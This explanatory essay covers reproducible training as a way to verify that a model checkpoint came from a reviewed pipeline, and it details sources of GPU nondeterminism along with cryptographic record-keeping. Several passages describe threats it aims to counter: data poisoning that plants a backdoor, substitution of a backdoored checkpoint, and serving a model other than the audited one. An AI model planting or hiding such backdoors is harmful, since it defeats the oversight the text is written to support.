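# Reproducible and deterministic training as a condition for reviewing a training pipeline

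## What a pipeline review approves and what ties it to a checkpoint

A training pipeline is the code, software environment, configuration, data and rules that specify how to train a machine-learning model. A run is one execution of a pipeline, including its restarts and any changes that people or programs make along the way. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in a run. An organisation can have people review the pipeline before the run starts. These reviewers approve a plan, and their approval applies to a particular checkpoint only if the run that produced it followed that plan. Outsiders can rely on the approval only if somebody can show that the run did so.

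Ordinary software has a well-tried answer to this problem, the reproducible build. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same program bit for bit, so an independent party can detect tampering by rebuilding the program. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues for the same practice in model training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, think that comparing outputs cannot work there, because two runs of the same procedure on the same cluster produce different weights. Much of this disagreement depends on what must be demonstrated to a reviewer.

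### What the reviewers read

According to Hatta, a trained model depends on the training code, the dataset, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the batch size), the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain and the hardware. Reviewers see most of these as documents. The code is a repository at a fixed version. Lock files and container images pin the software environment. A configuration file holds the hyperparameters, and a data manifest lists the training files and the proportions or order in which the run should use them. Seeds set the starting points of the random-number generators. The documents also include rules on who may intervene in the run by restarting it, changing a setting or skipping a batch, and on what grounds.

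Nobody reads all the code in a training pipeline's software stack. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical stack of 48 open-source AI projects and found 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. That stack also covers data collection and serving, but nobody reads all of the training part either. For most of the environment, a reviewer approves a list of version numbers. People also write less of the remaining code than they used to. Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

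The usual argument for reviewing a training pipeline is that examining the finished model is not enough. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, points out that nobody can check billions of parameters the way one checks code, and that a developer can tune a model to pass the tests it will face. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) makes a related point about poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data that leave no obvious trace in the finished system. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Testers will miss the backdoor unless they happen to hit on the trigger. Someone who reads the data manifest can at least ask where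 the documents came from, although 250 documents are very easy to miss among billions.

There is little measured evidence for this preference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with access only through an API (a query interface) did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the data helped. In their own experiments, Goyal and colleagues vary how far the auditor can see into the model, how many queries it may send and how much computing power it has, but they leave documentation and logs to later work. External evaluators also seldom if ever receive training data or even basic training documentation, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

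### A run as a chain of steps

Training proceeds in steps, and each step turns one state of the model into the next. In the notation of Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, with t counting the steps:

(θ_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = f(θ_t, s_t, d_t)

- θ_t stands for the model's weights before the step.
- s_t is the optimizer state, meaning whatever the update rule carries over from earlier steps, such as running averages of past gradients.
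- d_t is the batch of training data for this step.
- f is the update function: it measures the model's error on the batch, works out in which direction to change each weight, and changes it.

For f to be a function in the mathematical sense, the formula must include everything else that affects the result. The position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generators are easy to forget, and both fit most naturally into s_t. *AcroMELD* (2026), which describes a model that recovers fillable PDF forms, gives a fairly complete list of what to save: its checkpoints hold the state of the optimizer, the scheduler, the mixed-precision arithmetic, the random-number generators on every machine and the early-stopping rule.

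A run of T steps is then a chain:

(θ_0, s_0) → (θ_1, s_1) → … → (θ_T, s_T)

Training applies the update function f to each batch in turn, so the final weights follow from the initial state (θ_0, s_0), f and the ordered sequence of batches. A pipeline review covers a description of each of these three. Code and configuration describe f, the manifest and the shuffling seed describe the batches, and an initial seed or an existing checkpoint supplies the initial state.

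The cluster may of course execute some other function. Liu and Sharma write f̃ for the function that actually ran and compare it with the declared f. They count a step as invalid when the recorded result differs from what f gives on the recorded inputs:

I_f = the number of steps t for which (θ_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) ≠ f(θ_t, s_t, d_t)

A single invalid step can matter a great deal because every later state depends on it, even if all the later steps are valid.

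To count invalid steps, a verifier (the party that checks a claim about the run) needs a training transcript as well as the pipeline. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes this transcript as the hyperparameters, the sequence of data and a series of checkpoints from the run. Shavit adds that the verifier cannot simply repeat the whole run from the plan, because the trainer (the party that executes the run) would probably refuse to hand over its data, weights and hyperparameters.

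### Three claims, and how each can fail alone

Someone who wants to rely on a pipeline review for a model in use needs three claims to be true:

1. The pipeline that ran was the one the reviewers approved.
2. That run produced this checkpoint.
3. This checkpoint is the one now in use.

Suppose a bank's reviewers approve a pipeline for fine-tuning an existing model for customer service, and the manifest excludes customers' complaint letters. Claim 1 fails if an engineer starts the run from an old branch whose manifest still lists the letters. The checkpoint comes from that run and the bank serves it, but no reviewer approved the data. Claim 2 fails if the run goes exactly as approved but a script then registers last week's trial checkpoint as its output because the two files share a name. Claim 3 still holds in that case, because the bank serves the registered file. Claim 3 fails if the right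 run produces the right checkpoint but the serving machines keep loading the previous release. Each of these failures can happen by accident, but an insider could also cause any of them on purpose.

Liu and Sharma give two separate guarantees that correspond fairly closely to the first two claims. One bounds the probability that a verifier accepts a record with k or more invalid steps. The other bounds the probability that a verifier accepts a record with no invalid steps when the final checkpoint does not appear in it. Part of claim 1 still needs a separate check, in which someone compares the recorded batches with the approved manifest, because a step can be valid whichever batch it used. A run with no invalid steps may therefore still have trained on the complaint letters.

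Claim 3 looks like the easiest to check, since a finished checkpoint no longer changes. Aguirre and Millet warn that a dishonest provider could have an auditor certify one model and then put another into production without users being able to tell. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that operators periodically compare the served model with a reference fingerprint of the authorised one, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. No such stable reference exists during training, because the weights change at every step. However, operators often quantize a finished model before serving it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and time. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the quantized model keeps the same name but behaves slightly differently. Its file also differs from the trained checkpoint, even when the operator is honest, so a complete record has to cover the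 conversion as well.

### Honest drift and deliberate substitution

If a verifier reruns the approved pipeline and gets different weights, that alone doesn't show that the checkpoint came from a different pipeline, because two faithful runs can produce different weights. Computers round after almost every floating-point operation, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the last bits of the sum, and these differences build up over a training run.

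*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if repeating it on the same machine with the same software always gives the same bits. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware, such as a data-centre GPU and a laptop's processor. The "deterministic mode" of common deep-learning frameworks provides only determinism, so a verifier relying on it has to use the trainer's machines or an exact match for them. Bitwise reproducibility lets verifiers use their own hardware.

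Both properties appear to be achievable. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, report a language model of 1.6 billion parameters whose every training step outsiders can repeat bit for bit, though this makes training much slower. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far in calling training inherently non-reproducible, as do Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), who write in *SciCheck* that two honest runs never produce the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the two runs start from different random initial weights, but a pipeline can fix those with a seed. Still, both claims seem about right as a description of how most organisations train today.

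Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a backdoor. An auditor repeats the run on clean machines and gets different weights. When training is not deterministic, an honest run would also have led to a mismatch, so the auditor cannot tell whether the difference came from honest drift, a well-meant change that nobody wrote down, or deliberate substitution of the data, the update function or the checkpoint itself.

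A verifier can allow for honest drift between runs by setting a tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues have the verifier recompute a stretch of training and accept it if the result is within a distance δ of the recorded weights. They add that δ depends on the hardware, model architecture, dataset, checkpoint spacing and hyperparameters, so the verifier has to calibrate it beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff with two error rates. The check should accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − FalsePositive and a dishonest one with probability at most FalseNegative. Tightening the check reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms. A tolerance wide enough for honest drift also lets an attacker shift the weights by the same amount, and planting a few hundred documents may require only a small shift. With bitwise reproducibility,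 the verifier can set δ to zero, and any mismatch then has some cause other than rounding.

### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

Comparing a run with its record requires a record that the trainer cannot change without being detected. Cryptography has long had tools for this.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Publishing the hash of a dataset therefore commits a trainer to that dataset without revealing it, which is why cryptographers call the published value a commitment. The hash of a checkpoint identifies the file, but as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, nobody can learn from it how the file was produced.

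A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a release manager signs the sentence "the checkpoint with this hash came from that version of the code", readers can be confident that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, and someone who steals the key can produce equally valid signatures.

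A hash chain protects the order and completeness of a log. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If r_i is the i-th record and H the hash function, the chain is

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

Altering, dropping or inserting a record changes every later value of h, so publishing only the latest h commits a trainer to the entire history up to that point. Liu and Sharma build a signed chain of this sort with one record per training step. Each record holds short fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step.

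A Merkle tree does a similar job for a large set of items when the verifier will check only a few. The trainer hashes every item, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an item belongs to the set, the trainer hands over the item and the neighbouring hash at each level. For 1,024 checkpoints that means ten hashes, and the other 1,023 checkpoints can stay private. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer publish one root at the end of each epoch (a pass through the training data). A random draw after publication decides which stretches of the run the verifier will inspect. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those stretches and deletes the rest, which cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests.

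Engineers already use simple versions of these records. In *AcroMELD*, every checkpoint carries digests (hashes) of the data index, the resolved configuration and the implementation, including dependency lock files, which helps with the first two claims. The paper rightly cautions that this does not make an experiment correct. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, also addresses claim 3. Its system writes one manifest that connects the released weights to their training run and another that connects them to the address where users reach the model. However, it links one training stage to the next by checking that the later stage loaded its checkpoint from the path where the earlier stage saved one. If someone overwrote the file in place, this check would still pass, but comparing hashes would reveal the change.

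All these tools protect a record only after someone has made it. If a trainer invents a log and then hashes and signs it, the false log will still pass the hash and signature checks.

### Four views of how much a review needs

People disagree about what should connect the record to the computation. Advocates of exact replay, including Donaghy and colleagues, want every step to be bitwise reproducible, so that a verifier can recompute any step and check that the bits are identical. Advocates of sampled replay, following *Proof-of-Learning*, want the trainer to commit to a log and the verifier to recompute a few stretches of it, chosen randomly or strategically, usually with some tolerance for differences. Supporters of attested execution want hardware to sign a statement of which software ran and on which inputs, with no recomputation. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype of this for fine-tuning,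 using the security chips found in most servers.

The remaining view is that exact reproduction is unnecessary. On this view, an organisation should control and record every change to the pipeline, then test statistically whether a repeated run falls within the spread of honest runs.

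## Where nondeterminism enters a training run

How closely a replay can match the record depends on what makes honest runs differ. Some differences appear when the same machine repeats the same computation, and others appear only when the hardware or the number of GPUs changes. Most start with rounding inside a single sum, but a few have nothing to do with rounding.

### One sum with two answers

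FP32, the standard 32-bit floating-point format, keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. Between about 67 million and 134 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. The same three terms can therefore add up to two different answers:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 10^8 − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so unlike in exact arithmetic, the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. A script in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them up after each shuffle. It gets 102 different sums, all close to the exact answer, zero.

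Training consists largely of computing long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is the sum of hundreds or thousands of products of two numbers. The gradient, which the optimizer uses to update each weight, adds up contributions from every example in the batch. Engineers call such a sum a reduction, and the order in which the hardware adds its terms is the reduction order.

### Atomic additions

Running thousands of GPU threads at once does not necessarily make results vary, although the unpredictable order in which the threads finish is a common explanation for the variation. Thinking Machines tested this by multiplying the same two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on a GPU a thousand times. The GPU ran many threads at once, and the product was identical to the last bit every time.

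Kernels are the small programs that run on a GPU. Engineers typically write matrix-multiplication kernels to assign each block of the output to one GPU core, which adds up all the terms for its block in a fixed order. The cores may finish in any order, but they write to different places, so the order of finishing doesn't affect the result.

Results vary when several cores use atomic additions to update the same total. An atomic addition is an instruction that ensures every contribution reaches the total, but it adds them in whatever order they arrive. If 100 cores each add one number, the reduction order depends on small differences in timing and can change each time the kernel runs.

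A language model's forward pass, which computes its predictions, usually contains no atomic additions. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, often contains them because of attention. Attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on other tokens by comparing its query vector with their key vectors and taking a weighted average of their value vectors.

Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, trace the shared total to how FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, divides the keys and values among the cores. Each core can compute the gradients for its own keys and values independently. But the gradient for a query needs a contribution from every key, so many cores have to add to it, and the fast version of the kernel uses atomic additions for this. A deterministic version makes the cores add in a set order, which slows training. According to Yang,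 Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the engineers behind the DeepSeek-V4 models instead have each core write to its own buffer, and a later stage adds up the buffers in a fixed order.

A single atomic operation can make every training run produce different weights. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven classes. They removed every source of variation except one operation that adds values atomically. After ten epochs, no two runs had the same weights, although all the models reached similar losses (the loss is the error that training is meant to reduce).

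This kind of noise does not always follow a bell curve, though it is commonly assumed to. In tests that summed a million numbers, the noise followed a bell curve when the cores first added up blocks in a fixed order and used atomic additions only to combine the blocks, but not when every number was added atomically. A verifier who assumes bell-shaped noise could therefore set the wrong tolerance.

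### Kernel selection and split sums

Even if every kernel repeats its own results exactly, two runs can still differ because they use different kernels. Many kernels can multiply the same two matrices, and an autotuner times several of them on the machine being used and keeps the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, a second run of the same pipeline on the same machine may use a different kernel.

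Some libraries select a kernel by rule instead. NVIDIA's cuBLAS applies unpublished rules to the matrix dimensions. Pinning the library version helps but may not be enough. Yang and colleagues point out that the graphics driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code only when the program loads, so a driver update can also change the resulting bits. A lock file that covers only the Python packages would not record the driver version.

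Many of a kernel's settings affect only its speed. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction order can change with the number of threads that share a sum or the number of terms each thread holds, but not with how far ahead the kernel loads data or, in an ordinary matrix multiplication, the size of the output blocks. Their software compares compiled kernels and groups those that are sure to give identical bits, so that an autotuner can look for the fastest kernel within one group.

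Kernels often differ most in whether they split each sum across cores. If the output matrix is small, giving each block to one core leaves many cores idle. A split-K kernel (K is the length of the sum) cuts each sum into parts, adds up each part on a different core, and then combines the results.

Yang and colleagues used rounding to find where cuBLAS splits a sum into parts. They took a sum of 576 terms and set all of them to zero except 2^−15, which they put first, and the pair +1024 and −1024. In FP32, adding 2^−15 to 1024 gives 1024, because the small number is rounded away. The result is therefore zero if +1024 is in the same part of the sum as 2^−15. If the whole pair is in a later part, it cancels out there and the result is 2^−15. By moving the pair along the sum, they found that cuBLAS had split it into three parts of 192 terms.

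When a kernel splits a sum into parts, whether identical runs give the same result depends on how it combines them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists split-K among the sources of nondeterminism because thread scheduling can set the order of combination. Thinking Machines describes kernels that always combine the parts in the same order, so their results repeat exactly. These kernels may still split the sum at different points when the matrices change size.

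Thinking Machines shows how the size of a matrix multiplication can change its result. Its script multiplies only the top row of a 2,048-row matrix by a second matrix, then multiplies all 2,048 rows by the same second matrix and takes the top row of the result. The two rows should be mathematically equal, but in the test they differed by up to 1,669. The difference is this large mainly because the example adds very large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Each calculation gives the same bits every time it is repeated.

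This matters in training because a GPU often processes its share of a batch in smaller portions called micro-batches. Halving the micro-batch to save memory changes the size of the matrices and may therefore change the reduction order, even though the training examples are the same. Qiang and colleagues add that large-batch training usually keeps the cores busy without splitting sums, so turning off split-K slows it only slightly.

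### Different instructions and different chips

Different hardware can change the individual operations as well as their order. Donaghy and colleagues give the example of a × b + c, one of the most common calculations in a neural network. Some machine code multiplies, rounds, adds and rounds again, while a fused multiply-add rounds only once, after the addition.

In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, for example, a processor that multiplies 1.23 by 4.56 rounds the exact product, 5.6088, to 5.61. Subtracting 5.60 then gives 0.01. A fused multiply-add instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0088. Compilers for different chips differ in when they fuse the two operations, so the same source code can round once on one machine and twice on another.

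Hardware also differs in how it handles subnormal numbers, which are so small that a floating-point format can represent them only with fewer significant digits. They can be slow to compute with, so some hardware replaces them with zero. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs do this, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep subnormals by default. In FP32, numbers are subnormal below about 10^−38, which few calculations reach. In FP16, a 16-bit format, the threshold is about 0.00006, and gradients can easily be smaller than that.

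Even two generations of chips from one manufacturer can treat subnormal numbers differently. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, tested the matrix units of AMD's data-centre GPUs, the circuits that perform most of the arithmetic in training. With FP16 inputs, the MI100's matrix units keep subnormals, but those of its successors, the MI210 and MI250, do not support them.

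The matrix units also round differently. They take in several products at once and add them to a running total. To add numbers of very different sizes, a circuit first has to line up their digits, and the smallest numbers may lose digits in the process. Take this sum:

1 + 2^−24 + 2^−24

The exact answer, 1 + 2^−23, is an FP32 number. A circuit that adds all three terms exactly and rounds at the end returns that number. If a circuit keeps only 24 binary digits while aligning the terms, it loses both small terms and returns 1. Reordering the terms would not make the two circuits return the same result.

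Real chips differ in this way. Khattak and colleagues found that the MI100 adds four FP16 products to the running total exactly and then rounds to the nearest FP32 number. They cite earlier tests of three successive NVIDIA GPUs that found 24-bit accumulation in the V100, 25-bit in the A100 and 26-bit in the H100. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the arithmetic of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and finds that its matrix units cut off surplus digits instead of rounding them. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) tabulates the number of digits kept for alignment, the accumulator precision and the final rounding mode for eleven NVIDIA GPUs. Manufacturers do not document these details, so researchers had to discover them by feeding the chips specially chosen numbers.

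Two chips can comply with the same standard for a number format and still return different bits. MXFP4, which AMD and NVIDIA both build into their latest chips, stores numbers in 4 bits each, with one shared scale for every 32 numbers. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the specification defines how to encode the numbers but leaves the precision, rounding and order of the additions to the manufacturer.

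No setting changes how a matrix unit rounds, and in that sense Khattak and colleagues are right to conclude that software cannot make these units give reproducible results across devices. But software can avoid relying on that rounding. The CertiSum method checks which sums the matrix unit must have computed exactly and recomputes the others. In its developers' tests, AMD and NVIDIA chips then gave identical bits.

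### Sums that span several GPUs

A large model does not fit on one GPU, and training it on one would take far too long anyway. Engineers therefore divide the work, and most ways of dividing it also divide sums. Take four terms, 10^8, 1, −10^8 and 1, whose exact sum is 2. One GPU that adds them from left to right in FP32 gets

((10^8 + 1) − 10^8) + 1 = 1

If two GPUs add up two terms each and then combine their results, they get

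(10^8 + 1) + (−10^8 + 1) = 10^8 − 10^8 = 0

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The gradient for the whole batch is a sum over all the examples. Data parallelism splits this sum into one part per copy of the model, and micro-batches split each part further.

Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices inside a layer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the effect depends on the direction of the cut. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. If each GPU takes some of W's columns, it computes complete entries of the output, and the reduction order stays the same. If each GPU takes some of W's rows, it computes only part of every entry, and the GPUs have to add their results:

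XW = X_1 W_1 + X_2 W_2 + … + X_C W_C

Here C is the number of GPUs, and X_i and W_i are the pieces on GPU i. Changing C changes where every matrix is cut. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, generally use both kinds of cut. In each attention block and each feed-forward block, the first matrices are cut by columns and the last by rows, because each GPU then already holds the input it needs for its piece of the last matrix.

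Context parallelism splits a long text into stretches and gives one to each GPU. Attention has to add up contributions from keys and values in all the stretches, so dividing the text also splits the sum. Rhyner and colleagues note that in the backward pass, the result also depends on the order in which the stretches travel around the GPUs. Pipeline parallelism is the exception because it puts different layers on different GPUs, which doesn't split any sum. Zhang and colleagues therefore find that it does not affect determinism.

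The GPUs then combine their partial sums with a collective operation such as all-reduce, which adds up one number from each GPU and gives all of them the total. With partial sums p_1 to p_4, one algorithm might compute ((p_1 + p_2) + p_3) + p_4 and another (p_1 + p_2) + (p_3 + p_4). NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, selects the algorithm based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. Moving a job to a cluster with different wiring can therefore change the weights even if the configuration file stays the same.

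Frameworks also group gradients into buckets before sending them. Rhyner and colleagues point out that changing the number of GPUs can cause a framework to rebuild the buckets, which may change the order of addition again. Some newer NVIDIA systems add the gradients inside the network switches. Thinking Machines says this is deterministic on recent hardware with recent software, and points to a discussion thread on NCCL's GitHub page as the source.

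### Random numbers and data order

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and often for other steps such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. These numbers come from a formula called a generator, and the same seed reproduces them only with the same generator.

Donaghy and colleagues report that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed because each uses a different generator. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the generator runs across thousands of parallel threads, and which thread draws which number depends on how the software divides the computation. As a result, a larger array of random numbers may start with different values than a smaller one generated from the same seed. They fix this by computing each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

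Different random draws have a much larger effect than different rounding. Two runs with different initial weights have almost nothing in common from the first step, whereas runs that differ only in rounding start out almost identical and drift apart. If a verifier replays a run from the seed on another type of device and gets completely different weights, the seed is one of the first things to suspect.

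The order of the data can also change with the number of data loader workers, even when the seed is fixed. Suppose a loader divides eight documents, numbered 0 to 7, into consecutive blocks, one per worker, and builds each batch of four by taking the same number of documents from every worker. With two workers, the first gets documents 0–3 and the second gets 4–7, so the first batch contains 0, 1, 4 and 5. With four workers, each gets two documents and contributes one, so the first batch contains 0, 2, 4 and 6.

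As Donaghy and colleagues describe, each worker in a conventional loader has its own random-number generator and its own queue of preloaded documents. The document order usually repeats if the number of workers stays the same, but changes if that number changes. Two runs with different numbers of workers therefore give the update function different batches d_t at nearly every step, even though both follow the approved manifest. A reviewer who wants to know which documents the model saw before a certain checkpoint needs the actual order as well as the manifest. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a single order for the whole run before dividing the data among GPUs.

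### Two engines in reinforcement learning

Many language models go through a stage of reinforcement learning after their initial training. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers use two pieces of software for this. A sampling engine, optimised for speed, generates the answers. A training engine then calculates how probable each token was and updates the weights.

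The basic method assumes that both engines run the same model. Zhang and colleagues write its update as

θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) · ∇ log π(a, θ)]

- θ stands for the weights and μ for the size of the update.
- a is a token that the model with weights θ has generated, and R(a) is its reward.
- π(a, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the token, and ∇ log π(a, θ) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise it.
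- E is the average over the tokens that the model generates.

In practice, the sampling engine generates tokens from its own probabilities, and the training engine computes the gradient from its own. Both engines use the same weights, but their kernels and parallelism layouts usually differ, so their probabilities differ slightly. For example, a sampling engine often splits each layer across several GPUs for speed, while a training engine may use no tensor parallelism. Many methods weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which should be exactly 1 before the weights change. If the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.52, the ratio is 1.04 instead.

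Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own current outputs, and off-policy when it learns from another model's. The numerical mismatch between the two engines makes on-policy training slightly off-policy, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this can destabilise it. The effect is stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny change in a probability can send a token to a different subnetwork and change the result by much more than a rounding error. Zhang and colleagues' kernels remove the mismatch by making both engines add numbers in the same order.

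The sampling engine raises a second problem for a reviewer, because its output is training data. Thinking Machines explains that an engine serving many requests groups them into batches whose size depends on how many requests arrive together. A different batch size can change the reduction order, which occasionally changes which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. With ordinary kernels, a verifier therefore cannot count on regenerating the same answers from the approved code and seed, and will need a record of the answers.

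### How far honest runs drift apart

Rhyner and colleagues measured the combined effect of several of these sources. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, in MXFP4 for 200 steps, using one sequence of 4,096 tokens per step. They did this on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, once with educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) and once with source code (The Stack v3). All runs started from the same weights and optimizer state and read the same batches in the same order.

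The baseline runs on AMD and NVIDIA chips used each manufacturer's own matrix multiplication library and a standard fast attention kernel for each chip. Their losses differed from the first step. On web text, the median difference over the run was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%. On source code, the median was 1.19% and the largest was 20.10%.

The maxima need careful interpretation because each loss comes from a single sequence, and the same absolute difference is a larger percentage of a smaller loss. The two baselines also use different attention kernels, so differences in the matrix units do not explain the whole gap. Rhyner and colleagues had already removed several other differences by using the same lookup tables for some functions on both chips and the same explicit rounding in the loss and the optimizer, so two teams that each used their chip's ordinary software throughout might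 well see larger gaps.

A second experiment used only AMD hardware and changed the parallelism layout during the run. The batch was now four sequences of 4,096 tokens. Every 40 steps, the researchers saved a checkpoint and resumed with another layout: one GPU, then four with data parallelism, two with context parallelism, four with tensor parallelism and two with data parallelism. They compared this run with an uninterrupted one on a single GPU.

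The baseline for this test was CertiSum without exact arithmetic. Its losses matched the uninterrupted run at first but diverged at step 41, just after the first change of layout. They never matched again, and the difference reached 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on source code. A run that stopped at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run bit for bit, so saving and resuming did not cause the difference. With exact arithmetic, CertiSum kept the losses identical through all the layout changes, as it did between AMD and NVIDIA.

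These figures probably overstate the drift in most current training, which uses more precise formats. Rhyner and colleagues compared MXFP4 with BF16, a common 16-bit format, by moving the model from two GPUs to four before any training. The move changed 18 times as many of the model's next-token predictions in MXFP4 as in BF16. The drift over a full training run, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps, is also hard to predict. But the experiments show that a verifier with different hardware, or just a different number of GPUs, can follow the approved plan faithfully and still get a loss several percent away from the recorded one.

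### What a seed and a deterministic mode can fix

Reviewers will often find one line in a configuration file that sets a seed and another that turns on deterministic mode. NVIDIA's guide *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* explains what these settings do in the company's TAO training toolkit. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Deterministic mode stops the software from selecting kernels by timing, makes cuBLAS give the same results each time, and replaces the fast attention kernels with a slower one that avoids atomic additions.

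Some operations have no deterministic kernel. PyTorch, the framework underneath TAO, can stop with an error when it reaches one, but TAO configures it to print a warning and continue. A reviewer who sees "deterministic: true" in the configuration should also look for warnings in the log. PyTorch's documentation may have gaps, too. In 2024, Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they requested a deterministic version of an operation documented as having one. Even when everything works, NVIDIA expects identical results only with the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs.

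| Source | Does a fixed seed remove it? | Does deterministic mode remove it? | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic additions | No | Yes, if a deterministic kernel exists | Operations without such a kernel, perhaps with only a warning in the log |
| Kernel selection | No | It stops selection by timing | Changes of kernel with matrix size, GPU model, library or driver |
| Split sums within a GPU | No | Only for matrices of the same size | Different cuts after a change of batch or micro-batch size |
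| Fused multiply-add | No | No | Differences between compilers and between types of chip |
| Subnormal numbers | No | No | Hardware that keeps them and hardware that replaces them with zero |
| Rounding in matrix units | No | No | Differences between manufacturers and between chip generations |
| Data, tensor and context parallelism | No | No | Different cuts after a change of layout |
| Collective operations | No | No | Different orders of addition with another network, message size or number of GPUs |
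| Random draws | Yes, on the same type of device with the same division of work | No | Different draws on other devices or with another division of work |
| Data order | Yes, with the same number of workers | No | Different batches after a change in the number of workers |
| Mismatch between sampling and training engines | No | No, since each engine can repeat its own results and still differ from the other | Different probabilities for the same token, and sampled text that depends on server load |

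## How the executed run comes to differ from the reviewed pipeline

Rounding can make two runs end with different weights even if both follow the approved plan exactly, and long runs seldom follow it that closely. Between the review of the source code and the release of the checkpoint, people compile software, start jobs, replace broken machines and fix mistakes. Any of these steps may introduce something that no reviewer saw.

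### From source code to a running program

A commit is a saved version of a code repository, and its hash identifies every source file in it. But processors and GPUs execute machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. The machine code depends on the compiler's version and options and on the libraries that go into the program. It can also depend on the date or the name of the build directory, because some tools write these into the output. A training repository also relies on outside libraries, and if one is listed as "version 2.1 or later", builds in March and May can contain different code even though the commit is the same.

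An attacker who controls the build server can use this gap by leaving the repository alone and inserting malicious code during compilation, where people who review the commit will never see it. Hatta says this threat is why the Linux distributions Debian, Tails and NixOS have put so much work into reproducible builds. To get identical programs, developers pin the compiler, its options and every library, and they strip out dates and directory names. Independent parties can then compare hashes to spot a tampered build. Matching hashes don't show that the source is harmless, and they give no protection if every builder uses the same compromised compiler.

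Rebuilding a training image (a file with the training program and the libraries it needs) takes far less computing power than repeating a training run. An organisation whose training is not reproducible can therefore still let outsiders rebuild the image to confirm that its program came from the reviewed commit.

Engineers who pin everything still have to update sometimes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes a team that maintains its own version of the training framework torchtitan. In seven weeks the team merged changes from the original project 46 times, and any merge could have altered the sequence of random numbers. With each merge, the team runs 50 deterministic training steps and checks that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly match those of the earlier version. This check would miss a change that takes effect only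 after step 50.

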